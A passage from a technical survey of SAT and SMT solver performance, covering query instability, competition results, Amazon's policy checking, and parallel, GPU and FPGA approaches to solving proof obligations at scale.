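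Restricting the logic also reduces instability. In the Mariposa study, 0.5% of queries were unstable in a version of a security monitor written for a decidable fragment, compared with 4.3% in the Dafny version, even after excluding features that the first version lacked. However, that fragment allows loops and recursion only with fixed bounds.

Instability matters more when AI agents constantly rewrite code, because every rewrite produces new queries. If 2.6% of the 1.5 million daily obligations in the first section's cost model are unstable, and each of these fails after 5% of changes (the lowest rate that normally counts as unstable), nearly 2,000 correct proofs break every day. An agent that receives "unknown" cannot tell whether its code is wrong or the solver failed to find a valid proof, so it may try to fix correct code.

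Retries are an easy defence when a solver proves some variants of a query but not others. The variants are logically equivalent, so proving any one of them proves the original. If half the variants succeed and the attempts are independent, ten attempts find a proof 99.9% of the time. If only 5% succeed, ten attempts find one 40% of the time. The attempts can run in parallel to save time, but the verifier must run all ten before it rejects code that is wrong.

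Retries do not help much when an upgrade changes the solver's behaviour everywhere at once. Shah and colleagues report that when Verus upgraded from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0, proofs failed in six dependent projects as well as in Verus's own tests and standard library. A team can postpone the upgrade, but it then goes without fixes such as the new depth counting.

### Which logics are still hard

The annual SMT competition gives each solver 20 minutes per problem. SMT-COMP (2025) reports results for dozens of categories, of which these are a selection ("QF" in a category's name means quantifier-free):

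| Category | What the formulas contain | Best solver | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QF_Equality | Equality and functions | Yices2 | 3,821 of 3,821 |
| QF_Equality_LinearArith | The same with linear arithmetic | SMTInterpol | 1,798 of 1,936 (93%) |
| BV | Machine words, quantifiers | cvc5 | 952 of 1,040 (92%) |
| LIA | Linear integer arithmetic, quantifiers | Z3-alpha | 234 of 300 (78%) |
| Equality_NonLinearArith | Functions, nonlinear arithmetic, quantifiers | cvc5 | 6,722 of 10,232 (66%) |
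| Equality_MachineArith | Functions, machine arithmetic, quantifiers | cvc5 | 5,168 of 8,931 (58%) |
| QF_DT | Datatypes such as lists and trees | cvc5 | 167 of 352 (47%) |

The results mostly follow the theory. Solvers finish nearly everything in the first two categories when there are no quantifiers. The hardest large categories combine quantifiers with functions and difficult arithmetic, as program verification often does. Datatypes are an exception because they are hard here even without quantifiers.

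Giving solvers more time would probably not be enough to solve the remaining problems. In an SMT-COMP category that combines quantifiers, arrays, machine words and nonlinear arithmetic, cvc5 solved 1,479 of 2,520 problems, in an average of 1.9 seconds of processor time, but reached the 20-minute limit on another 994. Choosing a different solver can help more. On formulas with quantifiers, arrays and machine words, Bitwuzla solved 528 of 761 problems and cvc5 solved 214, according to SMT-COMP's *AUFBV (Single Query Track)* (2025).

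The clearest progress on verification queries is in the alternatives to Z3. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that cvc5 solved only about 14% of one Dafny project's queries, even after they converted the files to a format it could read. In the 2026 tests of another solver, Sundance, cvc5 solved 69.8% of a larger set that includes the same project, and Sundance solved 73.7%. The two cvc5 results are only roughly comparable because the 2026 set leaves out queries with machine words or nonlinear arithmetic. Z3 solved 98.0% of the 2026 set when it did not have to produce proofs, but the projects' developers had rewritten their code until Z3 accepted it.

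The organisers used fewer problems for 2026 because the previous competition had taken 9.98 years of processor time. *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) also bars a modified version of an existing solver from winning a category unless it improves the original's PAR-2 score by at least 10%. This is much harder in some categories than in others. Based on the 2025 figures, a variant of cvc5 would have to solve about 390 more problems in Equality_MachineArith, whereas a variant of Yices2 could meet the rule in QF_Equality by taking 0.05 seconds less per problem.

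### A billion queries a day

Amazon's cloud division runs SMT solvers at a scale that no software verification project approaches. Its Zelkova service checks access policies, the rules that determine who may read or change a customer's data. Suppose that a policy allows requests from network A, from network B or from organisation 2, but denies requests from B unless they come from organisation 1. Zelkova translates this into a formula:

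```
allowed = (net = A  or  net = B  or  org = 2)
          and not (net = B  and  org ≠ 1)
```

A solver checks whether organisation 2 can get in through network B by testing whether "allowed", "net = B" and "org = 2" can all be true at once. They cannot, so the policy blocks every such request.

By 2022, the load had grown from about a thousand solver calls a day to a billion within five years. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* gives a figure of over a billion for SAT and SMT calls together. More recently, the University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* puts cvc5 alone at about one billion calls a day, and Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* reports billions of queries a day. Amazon has also begun using cvc5 in Kiro, its programming environment for AI agents, to analyse specifications and generate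 tests.

A billion queries a day is about 11,600 a second, or roughly a twelfth of the load that all of GitHub's September commits would create at 50 obligations each. The number of queries alone is therefore within reach of existing data centres.

But Amazon's policy queries are much easier than most obligations about code. A policy is a short list of conditions with no loops, so it needs no invariants, and a question about one request needs no quantifiers. Every query also uses the same translation, which specialists have tuned for years. In theory, wildcards in names make the problem PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder than SAT, but real policies rarely come near the worst case. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* reports that checking whether a policy opens data to the public took less than three seconds for 99.999% of the policies tested.

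Customers don't have to write specifications either. Amazon first asked them to state which access was acceptable, and few could. Its Access Analyzer now uses the solver to work out who has access and lists the results in ordinary terms, such as "organisation 2 can read this data". The customer only has to decide whether the access in each entry is intended. This works because the question is the same for almost every policy, whereas each function in a program has its own purpose. Whalen distinguishes these real-time security checks from the company's large queries about code and hardware, which are at the limit of what current solvers can handle.

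At this volume, even rare failures affect customers. If a check times out, Amazon treats the data as public and blocks access, which is safe but can lock out legitimate users who have changed nothing. When engineers tried to replace the solver CVC4 with its successor, cvc5, they found that cvc5 solved some queries that CVC4 could not but timed out on others. After a fix, cvc5 still took twice as long on many easy queries. Shuffling the queries also affected its running times more than CVC4's. Amazon kept both solvers and runs them alongside two versions of Z3, using whichever answer comes first.

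## Solving on many processor cores

Amazon's four solver versions form a portfolio, the simplest way to use several processor cores for one proof obligation. Other parallel solvers divide the search among cores or exchange the clauses each core learns. All these methods can shorten the wait for an answer, but they usually increase the total computation.

### Portfolios

A portfolio gives the whole formula to several solvers and stops them all as soon as one finishes. The solvers have to differ, or they would all repeat the same search. Developers can combine different programs, or run one program with different random seeds, restart intervals or initial guesses for the variables.

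Suppose solver A needs 10 seconds for one obligation and 900 for another, while solver B needs 400 and 20. Solver B alone would take 420 seconds for the pair, less than solver A. A portfolio that runs both at once takes 30 seconds and uses 60 core-seconds. Solving times for unstable SMT queries can differ by this much.

However, only the work of the first solver to finish counts, so a portfolio can never be faster than its best member. *MallobSat* (Schreiber and Sanders, 2024) cites a calculation by Bach and colleagues, who used competition results to find the best possible portfolio of each size. Adding solvers beyond about 20 hardly helped, so a pure portfolio on a thousand cores would waste most of the computing power.

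### Splitting the search space

Cube-and-conquer divides the formula into parts that different cores can solve independently. For each part, the solver assumes that a set of literals, called a cube, is true. Splitting on the variables x and y gives four cubes: both true, both false, and the two mixed cases. Every assignment fits one of them, so the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when all four parts are.

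The best-known result of this method concerns Pythagorean triples, whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². The problem is whether one can colour every number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Each triple gives two clauses, which for 3, 4 and 5 are (x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅) and (¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅). After simplification, the formula has 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses, far fewer than many industrial formulas.

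*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) describes how a program chose which variables to split on. The program set a candidate variable to true, propagated the consequences and scored how much tighter the formula became. It then did the same for false and multiplied the two scores. Multiplication favours even splits, since scores of 10 and 10 give 100, while 19 and 1 give 19.

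The program produced a million cubes in about 1,000 seconds. It then split each cube into thousands of smaller ones, which a single solver worked through in turn, reusing the clauses it had learned. Splitting took 21,900 CPU-hours and solving took 13,200, or about two days in total on 800 cores. The run showed that no valid colouring exists. The researchers had estimated 300,000 CPU-hours with the splitting program's default settings. Tuning the splits by hand therefore saved more computation than several thousand extra cores could have supplied in those two days.

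*Happy Ending* (2024) shows even more clearly how much depends on the split. It proves that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form an empty convex hexagon. The proof took about 17,300 CPU-hours, and the speedup on 1,000 two-core machines was practically linear. The researchers compared several splits on an easier, related problem:

| Split | Parts | Total CPU time | Slowest part |
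|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | about 1,000 hours (estimate) | the same |
| By hand, coarse | 57 | 521 hours | 29 hours |
| By hand, medium | 7,393 | 231 hours | 16 minutes |
| By hand, fine | 312,418 | 607 hours | 67 seconds |
| Automatic | 8,192 | about 10,000 hours (estimate) | over 27 hours |

The medium split reduced the total computation by a factor of four, even before any parallel speedup. The fine split repeated so much work across its parts that the total rose again. With the coarse split, the proof would take at least 29 hours on any number of machines, because one part takes that long. The automatic split was ten times worse than no split.

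Automatic tools do not always fail this badly. *From the Finite to the Infinite* (2025) reports that general-purpose tools worked well on a different mathematical problem. Some proofs of this kind also don't need a supercomputer. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) uses cube-and-conquer to show that certain patterns of majority preference cannot arise from five voters. Its main computations each took between 25 and about 1,300 core-hours, including proof checking.

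Splitting is riskier for industrial proof obligations, where the contradiction often involves only a small part of the formula. If the contradiction does not involve the variable chosen for the split, each part needs the entire proof. Ten such splits produce 1,024 copies of the same work, so a thousand cores finish no sooner than one. Schreiber and Sanders note that a split can also produce a trivial part. The core solving that part soon needs new work, and after many such splits the cores spend more time communicating than solving.

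### Sharing learned clauses

The most successful general-purpose parallel solvers give every core the whole formula and let the cores exchange learned clauses. This is safe because a learned clause follows from the formula alone, whatever decisions the core made before learning it. Short clauses are usually the most useful. A clause with three literals rules out an eighth of all assignments, while one with 20 literals rules out about a millionth.

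MallobSat, the solver that Schreiber and Sanders developed, works as follows:

1. Every core runs its own CDCL search.
2. Twice a second, each group of cores submits its best new clauses, mostly short ones.
3. The system merges these lists, removes duplicates, and keeps the best clauses up to a limit on the total volume.
4. It filters out clauses that it has already shared in the last few seconds.
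5. All the solvers import the remaining clauses and continue their searches.

Schreiber and Sanders tested how much the exchange contributes by running 768 copies of one solver, CaDiCaL, with and without sharing. They also switched on and off the settings that make the copies behave differently. The numbers of competition problems solved within five minutes were:

| | With sharing | Without sharing |
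|---|---|---|
| Varied settings | 324 | 223 |
| Identical settings | 323 | 120 |

Running 768 identical copies is no better than running one unless they share clauses. When they do, they perform almost as well as varied copies, because the clauses reach them at slightly different moments, which is enough to make their searches diverge. Sharing helped most on unsatisfiable formulas, which correspond to completed proofs. With varied settings, it raised the number of unsatisfiable formulas solved from 70 to 166, but the number of satisfiable ones only from 153 to 158.

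Sharing still loses efficiency as the number of cores grows. A thousand solvers learn far more clauses than any one of them can import without slowing down, so most clauses stay on the core that learned them. Different cores also learn the same clauses. When MallobSat blocked any clause it had shared in the previous 15 seconds, it filtered out more than half of the clauses the cores submitted.

Some steps also have to wait for others. Katsirelos and colleagues found in 2013 that typical solver proofs contain bottlenecks, which are clauses that lie on every longest chain of reasoning. Steps that depend on these clauses can't start until the clauses are derived, however many cores are available. It is unclear how much this limits parallel solvers, because they don't have to reproduce a sequential solver's proof, and another proof of similar length may have fewer bottlenecks.

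### From HordeSat to MallobSat

In 2015, HordeSat reached a median speedup of 13 on 2,048 cores, an efficiency of only 0.6%. Its median speedup was slightly higher on 1,024 cores. Its developers also reported that the average speedup on difficult problems was greater than the number of cores, but Schreiber and Sanders object to taking the arithmetic mean of ratios. If solver A is ten times faster than B on one problem and ten times slower on another, the arithmetic mean makes each solver appear 5.05 times faster than the other, while the geometric mean is correctly 1.

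MallobSat is HordeSat's successor. Compared with a leading sequential solver on problems that both could solve, it achieved:

| Cores | Median speedup | Efficiency | Speedup in total time | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6.5 | 27% | 12 | 51% |
| 384 | 19 | 4.9% | 63 | 16% |
| 3,072 | 41 | 1.3% | 159 | 5.2% |

The total-time figures are higher because slow problems account for most of the total, and parallel solving helps most on these. On the 40 problems that took the sequential solver over an hour, the mean speedup on 3,072 cores was 419, an efficiency of nearly 14%. The parallel solver was slower on 14 problems, each of which took the sequential solver less than 1.4 seconds.

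The comparison with 2015 is only approximate, because the problems and the sequential solver were different. Schreiber and Sanders therefore reran an updated HordeSat on the newer problems with 1,536 cores. HordeSat's median speedup was 17.5, and MallobSat's was 33. When MallobSat used the same underlying solver as HordeSat, its median fell to 20, which means that much of the improvement came from better sequential solvers.

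MallobSat does not need a fast network. On 640 cores, it solved 325 problems with a supercomputer network and 324 with ordinary Gigabit Ethernet, so a company could run it on much cheaper equipment.

### The 2026 competition: shorter waits

MallobSat won the SAT Competition's parallel track for the first time in 2025, with nearly identical solvers on almost all cores, according to SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025). The 2026 version, from the same group, won again. SAtRes gives these results for the winners of each track, from which the computing time allowed per problem follows:

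| Track | Cores | Time limit | Core-seconds allowed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 5,000 s | 5,000 | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 s | 32,000 | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 s | 160,000 | 301 |

The cloud solver's extra cores mostly shortened waits. It could use 32 times as much computing as the sequential solver and solved 25 more problems, or 9%. It could use five times as much as the 32-core solver and solved one more. But it had only 200 seconds per problem, one twenty-fifth of the sequential solver's limit.

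These figures do not isolate the effect of the cores, because the time limits and solvers also differ. In the parallel track, the runner-up solved 282 problems on the same number of cores, so the choice of solver mattered almost as much as going from one core to 32. The cloud track had only one qualified entrant in 2026: Mallob, the larger system that contains MallobSat. The organisers had skipped that track in 2025 because it was too demanding to run.

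Mallob succeeds partly because it keeps most cores busy during preprocessing. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes how it starts searching the original formula immediately while separate programs simplify the formula and break its symmetries. When a simpler formula is ready, Mallob gradually moves the cores over to it. A second version of Mallob, which checked its proofs during the search, solved considerably fewer problems.

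In a more direct test by Schreiber and Sanders, using many cores shortened the wait for engineers but did not increase the number of problems solved. A sequential solver given up to 32 hours per problem solved 331 of 400. MallobSat, running on 1,536 cores with a limit of five minutes per problem, solved the same number, although it was allowed four times as much core time.

Parallel solving sometimes makes unsolved problems solvable in practice. Schreiber and Sanders selected 100 problems that apparently no solver had solved, and MallobSat solved 22 of them on 3,072 cores with a 20-minute limit. One was a verification problem for a processor that can start up to 16 instructions per cycle out of order. It had gone unsolved in three competitions since 2010. MallobSat solved it in 859 seconds, using about 730 core-hours.

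### Parallel SMT solving

SMT solvers that use bit-blasting can benefit directly from this progress. *Massively Parallel Bit-Precise Verification with Bitwuzla and Mallob* (Schreiber, Niemetz and Preiner, 2026) connects Bitwuzla to Mallob.

One query to Bitwuzla can trigger thousands of SAT calls, most of them trivial. Mallob adds a delay of 5 to 10 milliseconds per call, so 5,000 trivial calls could waste up to 50 seconds. The combined system therefore tries every call on a local solver first and uses the other cores only if the local solver needs more than a few milliseconds.

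The table gives mean speedups on problems that took sequential Bitwuzla at least 300 seconds, drawn from many logics. The last column gives the number of problems solved with a 300-second limit in one category, machine-word arithmetic without quantifiers.

| Cores | Mean speedup | Efficiency | Bit-vector problems solved, of 155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 40 |
| 48 | 9.9 | 21% | 109 |
| 192 | 12.5 | 6.5% | 118 |
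| 768 | 15.6 | 2.0% | 122 |

Going from 48 to 768 cores multiplies the hardware by 16 but the speedup by only 1.6. The jump from 40 to 109 solved problems is impressive, but it partly reflects the choice of problems. The set was chosen to include 60 that had taken sequential Bitwuzla between 5 and 20 minutes, and 50 that it had not solved in 20 minutes. Sequential Bitwuzla could solve only 105 of the 155 problems in 20 minutes, so the 768-core system must have solved at least 17 of the other 50.

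The same 155 problems also allow a rough comparison of parallel strategies on 48 cores. Bitwuzla solved 109 with Mallob and 79 with Gimsatul, another clause-sharing SAT solver. A version of Bitwuzla that splits the search space solved 63. A portfolio built on Yices2 solved only 18, but Schreiber and colleagues point out that the selected problems did not suit most of its configurations.

The gains were much smaller on incremental queries, where a tool sends the solver a series of related queries and each has to wait for the previous answer. For incremental bit-vector problems that took at least a second, the mean speedup was 2.6 on 48 cores and 2.9 on 768 cores, where efficiency was 0.4%. In the incremental category for bit-vectors with quantifiers, the parallel system was slower than the sequential one. Bounded model checkers and IC3 also generate long series of related queries, so they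 may gain more from running several methods side by side than from parallelising each query.

Quantifiers limited the gains on single queries too. Sequential Bitwuzla and the 768-core system each solved 51 of 151 problems that combine machine words, arrays, functions and quantifiers. Program verifiers often produce formulas with this combination.

*Parallel SMT Solving via Dynamic Partitioning, Core-Guided Pruning, and Backbone Detection* (Shapiro, Lerner and Bjørner, 2026) describes a new parallel version of Z3 that splits the search space only when the solver gets stuck. All threads start on the whole formula, and each can run into up to 1,000 conflicts before reporting back. If the formula is still unsolved, the system may split it on a statement that contributed heavily to recent conflicts. Each thread then gets a part to work on and a higher conflict limit.

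The system also reduces the work wasted on irrelevant splits. Suppose a thread refutes the part in which a, b and c are true. Z3 reports which of these assumptions the refutation used. If it used only a, the system closes every part in which a is true, including those that other threads are still searching. If one refutation used a and b, and another used a and ¬b, the system combines them by resolution and again closes every part in which a is true. A refutation that used none of the assumptions proves that the whole problem is unsatisfiable.

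Shapiro and colleagues tested the system on 239 hard problems from six quantifier-free arithmetic categories of the SMT competition, with a 20-minute limit. Sequential Z3 solved 33 and the parallel version solved 50. AriParti, a parallel solver designed for arithmetic, had the next largest gain, solving 13 more problems than its sequential version. Two parallel versions of cvc5 gained only four and two.

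The comparison slightly favours Z3, which ran three helper threads on top of the eight search threads every system had. Only 5 of its 17 additional results were proofs of unsatisfiability, and none of the problems contained quantifiers, so the experiment gives little indication of how much the system would help with typical Dafny or Verus queries. The system also shares only single-literal clauses so far, although MallobSat's results suggest that sharing longer ones could help considerably.

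### Many obligations at once

Low efficiency matters less when there are many obligations to solve, because each core can work on a different one. Suppose a company has 384 obligations that each take an hour on one core. Solving them one after another on all 384 cores, with MallobSat's total-time speedup of 63, would take about six hours. Solving them all at once, with one core for each, would take one hour. The gain is this large only because the obligations are equally hard. In practice, most cores would finish early and sit idle while a few hard obligations kept running.

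Mallob avoids this by changing the number of cores per job while the jobs are running. Each job is a tree of processes that can grow or shrink. A new process receives the formula from its parent, starts its solvers and begins exchanging clauses with the other processes. If Mallob later moves the process to another job, those left in the original job can still use the clauses it shared.

Schreiber and Sanders submitted 400 competition problems at once and counted how many Mallob solved in two hours:

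| Cores | Fixed, equal shares | Shares that change |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 303 | 319 |
| 1,600 | 316 | 334 |
| 6,400 | 332 | 347 |

With changing shares, 400 cores solved more problems than 1,600 cores with fixed shares, and 1,600 cores solved more than 6,400 with fixed shares. Changing shares also solved more than giving all cores to one problem at a time, which would have solved only 328 problems on 1,536 cores, even with the problems sorted perfectly from fastest to slowest.

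A fleet of AI agents would create this kind of workload. Agents submit proof obligations at irregular times, most of which a solver settles in milliseconds, and an agent often has to wait until it knows whether its code is correct. While some agents are writing code, Mallob can use their share of the cores for another agent's hard proof. It also accepts jobs from different users and allots cores by priority, so a proof that blocks a release could get more cores than a routine recheck. Mallob's use with proof assistants is still at an early stage. Schreiber (2025), in *Distributed SAT / SMT backend*, asked the Lean community whether it would be interested in using Mallob as a solver.

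The first section's cost model assumed that 1,500 hard obligations a day time out after an hour. If each instead needed exactly one hour on a single core, they would keep about 63 cores busy. At the speedups measured for Bitwuzla with Mallob, running each obligation on 48 cores would cut the wait from an hour to six minutes and require about 300 cores in total. With 768 cores per obligation, the wait would fall to just under four minutes, but the company would need about 3,100 cores. Once a wait is down to a few minutes, additional cores would probably be more useful on other obligations.

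## GPUs, FPGAs and custom chips for solving

AI companies have filled data centres with graphics processors (GPUs), which do far more arithmetic per second than ordinary processor cores. If GPUs ran SAT solvers well, the machines that generate code could also prove it correct. Researchers have tried to speed up solvers with GPUs, reprogrammable chips and custom chips, and many report speedups of 10 to 1,000 times. These figures often come from tests on tiny formulas, comparisons with weak baselines or tasks that do not involve proving anything.

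### Why CDCL runs badly on a GPU

A GPU runs thousands of threads in groups of 32, called warps. All threads in a warp carry out the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data. If they need different branches of the program, the GPU runs those branches one after another. Regular memory access also helps, because a GPU can combine a warp's reads into one if they cover consecutive words in memory (Osama, Wijs and Biere, 2023, *Certified SAT solving with GPU accelerated inprocessing*). Neural networks suit this design because they mostly multiply large matrices, so thousands of threads can perform the same steps on neighbouring numbers.

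CDCL is a poor match for GPUs. Each decision depends on the consequences of earlier ones, and propagation reads clauses scattered across memory, doing only a few comparisons on each. A GPU hides memory delays by switching to another warp while one waits for data, but a single CDCL search rarely has enough independent work for that.

Watched literals save a lot of work on a CPU but add to the problem on a GPU. The search for a new literal to watch takes longer in some clauses than in others, and each clause may then move to a different list, so 32 threads handling 32 clauses soon need different instructions.

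*SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to run propagation on a GPU. Two of them reported speedups of up to 15 and 6.7 times, but only over simple CPU programs that scan the clauses instead of watching literals. None of the reviewed GPU work on SAT reports faster propagation than a CPU achieves with watched literals.

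### What a tenfold faster propagation step gains

Propagation takes 80–90% of a solver's running time, according to both Govindasamy, Esfandiari and Garcia (2024), in *Accelerating Boolean Constraint Propagation for Efficient SAT-Solving on FPGAs*, and Han, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *HiM*. Many hardware designs therefore accelerate only this step. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole program. If propagation takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

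**overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Suppose a run takes 1,000 seconds, 900 of them in propagation. Making propagation ten times faster cuts those 900 seconds to 90, but the other 100 remain. The run now takes 190 seconds, so it is 5.3 times faster.

| Propagation becomes | Overall speedup if p = 80% | Overall speedup if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 10 times faster | 3.6 | 5.3 |
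| 100 times faster | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| Instantaneous | 5 | 10 |

These figures assume that the processor and the accelerator exchange data instantly. If the 1,000-second run makes 200 million decisions and each one requires a one-microsecond exchange, communication adds 200 seconds. The run then takes 390 seconds, and the speedup falls to 2.6.

Even the full 5.3-fold speedup helps little with obligations whose solving time grows exponentially. The time needed to check the merge sort program in the section on bounded model checking doubled with about every 4.8 added loop iterations. If that trend continued, a solver 5.3 times faster could raise the bound from 50 to about 61 in the same time.

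### Simplifying formulas on the GPU

One way around the problem is to keep the search on the CPU and give the GPU a more regular task. *GPU Acceleration of Bounded Model Checking with ParaFROST* (Osama and Wijs, 2021) presented the first tool to speed up bounded model checking with a GPU. A single CPU thread runs the CDCL search and periodically sends the clauses to the GPU, which simplifies the formula and returns it.

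Simplification suits a GPU because it can eliminate many variables at once. Two variables are independent if no clause contains both, so two threads can eliminate them without touching the same clauses. ParaFROST picks a large set of independent variables and gives each one a thread.

Memory is the main constraint. Eliminating a variable creates new clauses before the old ones disappear, and the GPU in the experiments had only 11 GB. Each thread first counts the clauses and literals it would add. The GPU adds up these counts to assign each thread its own section of memory, and a thread doesn't eliminate its variable if the new clauses would not fit. ParaFROST also stores clauses compactly, using 24 bytes for a clause with three literals, compared with 40 in CaDiCaL.

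Formulas from bounded model checking contain a lot to remove. Osama and Wijs used CBMC to check data structures from Amazon's C code, with loop bounds from 8 to 1,000. The largest formula had 13 million variables, 65% of them redundant. With a limit of one hour per problem, the results were:

| Solver used with CBMC | Verified, of 168 | PAR-2 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniSat | 143 | 1,219 |
| CaDiCaL | 143 | 1,226 |
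| ParaFROST, CPU only | 154 | 824 |
| ParaFROST with GPU | 155 | 765 |
| ParaFROST with GPU and multiple decisions | 155 | 743 |

ParaFROST verified 12 more programs than CaDiCaL, but it also verified 11 of those without the GPU, so most of the improvement came from better software and settings tuned for large formulas. The GPU made ParaFROST 1.3 times faster on average (geometric mean) and up to 18 times faster on individual problems. The average speedup rose to 1.6 times when the solver also made several decisions at once, a technique that does not need a GPU.

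The gain is modest, but it applies to real verification problems and complete proofs. Osama and colleagues later added proof certificates that cover the GPU's simplifications, and an independent checker accepted every certificate.

### Gradient search finds solutions, not proofs

Other researchers replace part of the search with the kind of computation GPUs do best. Dai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TurboSAT*, turn the evaluation of clauses into a matrix multiplication. Each row of the first matrix is a clause, with a 1 for every literal it contains. Each column of the second matrix is an assignment, with a 1 for every true literal. For two clauses and the assignment "x true, y false", the product is:

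```
            x  ¬x   y  ¬y      assignment      true literals
x ∨ y       1   0   1   0    × (1, 0, 0, 1)  =  1
¬x ∨ y      0   1   1   0                    =  0
```

The zero means the assignment violates the second clause. Adding columns lets the program test many assignments at once. The program derives each 0 or 1 in an assignment from a real number, which it adjusts step by step to satisfy more clauses, much as training adjusts the weights of a neural network.

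Once an assignment satisfies over 99% of the clauses, TurboSAT fixes the values with the highest confidence, usually only about 20, as a hint. Many CPU threads then run CaDiCaL, each starting from a different hint. One thread starts without a hint in case all the hints are bad.

TurboSAT solved 165 of the 179 satisfiable problems from the 2024 SAT Competition, 22 more than CaDiCaL, and its PAR-2 score was 2.3 times better. But it used up to two NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and 141 CPU threads, while CaDiCaL used one thread. A portfolio of 141 differently configured CaDiCaL threads would also have solved more problems than a single thread, so the comparison does not show how much the GPUs contributed.

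GaloisSAT, whose PAR-2 scores appeared in the section on solver progress, takes a similar approach with a different algebraic encoding. On satisfiable problems, it generates 100 hints for 100 CPU threads. When Kim and colleagues tested the hints one by one, Kissat found a solution from 79% of them. It solved 88% of the same problems without hints. A typical hint is therefore no better than starting without one, and much of GaloisSAT's 8.41-fold gain probably comes from trying 100 different hints in parallel.

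Hints cannot prove that a formula is unsatisfiable. Even if an assignment satisfies 999,999 of a million clauses, the formula may have no solution. For unsatisfiable problems, GaloisSAT instead uses the GPU to choose where to split the search. It takes the seven variables with the least certain values, and each of 128 CPU threads solves the formula for one of the 2⁷ combinations of those values. Its PAR-2 score was 1.29 times better than Kissat's.

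The benefit of parallel threads depends heavily on whether the formula is satisfiable. If it is, only one thread needs to find a solution. If each of 100 hints had an independent 5% chance of leading to a quick solution, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. Proving a formula unsatisfiable requires finishing every part of the search. If each of 128 parts had an independent 99% chance of finishing within the time limit, all of them would finish only 28% of the time.

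For verification, the 1.29 figure matters more, because only an "unsatisfiable" result completes a proof. Finding counterexamples faster helps only while the code still has bugs. When Kim and colleagues chose the splitting variables arbitrarily, the result was worse than with no split, so the GPU's choices were evidently useful. Even so, 128 threads solved only 11 more of the 214 unsatisfiable problems than one thread did.

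Kim and colleagues also sorted the problems into satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones beforehand. A real user does not know which kind a problem is, so they would have to run both methods side by side, either with fewer threads for each or with twice the hardware.

The GPU stage itself scales well. Going from two to eight GPUs made GaloisSAT's gradient search 3.4 times faster. *Accelerated Fourier SAT* (Christopher and Gretton, 2026) reports that a related solver's throughput grows almost linearly across several accelerators. That solver handles constraints that depend only on how many of their literals are true, such as "exactly two of these five". But it is also a local search, so more GPUs only speed up its search for solutions.

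### Propagating thousands of assignments at once

The largest credible GPU speedup comes from a task with many independent searches. Before manufacturing a chip, designers simulate its circuit with random inputs that satisfy constraints, such as those that drive it towards a rare output. Each valid input is a solution of a Boolean formula, so designers need a program that samples many different solutions quickly.

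Nadel and colleagues built a GPU sampler called GPAP-S. It runs thousands of searches on the same formula, each making random decisions and propagating the consequences. GPAP-S discards any search that reaches a conflict, without learning a clause or backtracking. If a search assigns every variable without a conflict, it has found a solution.

GPAP-S uses an old alternative to watched literals. For each clause it stores the number of literals that are not yet false, along with the sum of their index numbers. Take the clause (x₂ ∨ ¬x₅ ∨ x₇), whose literals have the indices 2, 9 and 12:

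| Event | Literals left | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 23 |
| ¬x₅ becomes false | 2 | 14 |
| x₂ becomes false | 1 | 12 |

When one literal is left, the sum equals that literal's index, so x₇ must be true. Every update is the same short subtraction, and the thread never reads the clause's literals. On a CPU, this method is usually slower than watched literals because the program must update every clause that contains the false literal and undo those updates when it backtracks, which GPAP-S never does.

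Each search needs its own counts and sums, so memory limits how many can run at once. A formula with 32,000 clauses needs about 128 KB per search, and a 24 GB GPU has room for roughly 100,000 searches. The largest formula in the tests had 1.1 million clauses and still left room for 5,161 searches.

Nadel and colleagues compared GPAP-S with CMSGen, a sampler based on CDCL that ran on one core. GPAP-S was 83 to 1,571 times faster on average, depending on the circuits and targets, or 31 to 494 times faster with preparation included. Since different cores can draw samples independently, a few dozen to a few hundred cores might match the GPU's end-to-end rate. CMSGen was faster on five circuits with rare targets, where almost every random search ended in a conflict and CMSGen could learn from its conflicts.

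Sampling is testing, so even a billion samples prove nothing about the remaining inputs. But the same engine could help with proofs. Nadel and colleagues suggest using it for look-ahead, in which a solver tries many assignments to choose a good split. In the Pythagorean triples proof from the previous section, splitting took 21,900 of 35,100 CPU-hours. If a GPU made that time negligible, the overall speedup would be 2.7 by Amdahl's law.

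### FPGAs and the time to compile a formula

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. An instance-specific solver turns one formula into a circuit, with gates for each clause, so the chip can evaluate all clauses in the same cycle. *Using configurable computing to accelerate Boolean satisfiability* reports running times more than 100 times shorter than a workstation's on many problems, even though the FPGA's clock was 100 times slower.

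Each new formula needs a new circuit, however, and compiling one can take hours. Govindasamy and colleagues cite a design that solved a small pigeonhole formula 6.66 times faster than MiniSat. Compiling the circuit took 50 seconds, while MiniSat solved the formula in less than 0.064 seconds. Even if that speedup held for harder formulas, a circuit that took 50 seconds to compile would save time overall only when MiniSat needed about a minute or more. With a three-hour compilation, MiniSat would have to need more than about three and a half hours. *FPGA-based SAT solver architecture with near-zero synthesis and layout overhead* (2000) already listed compile time as an obstacle, together with slow clocks and the simplicity of the algorithms that fit on the chip.

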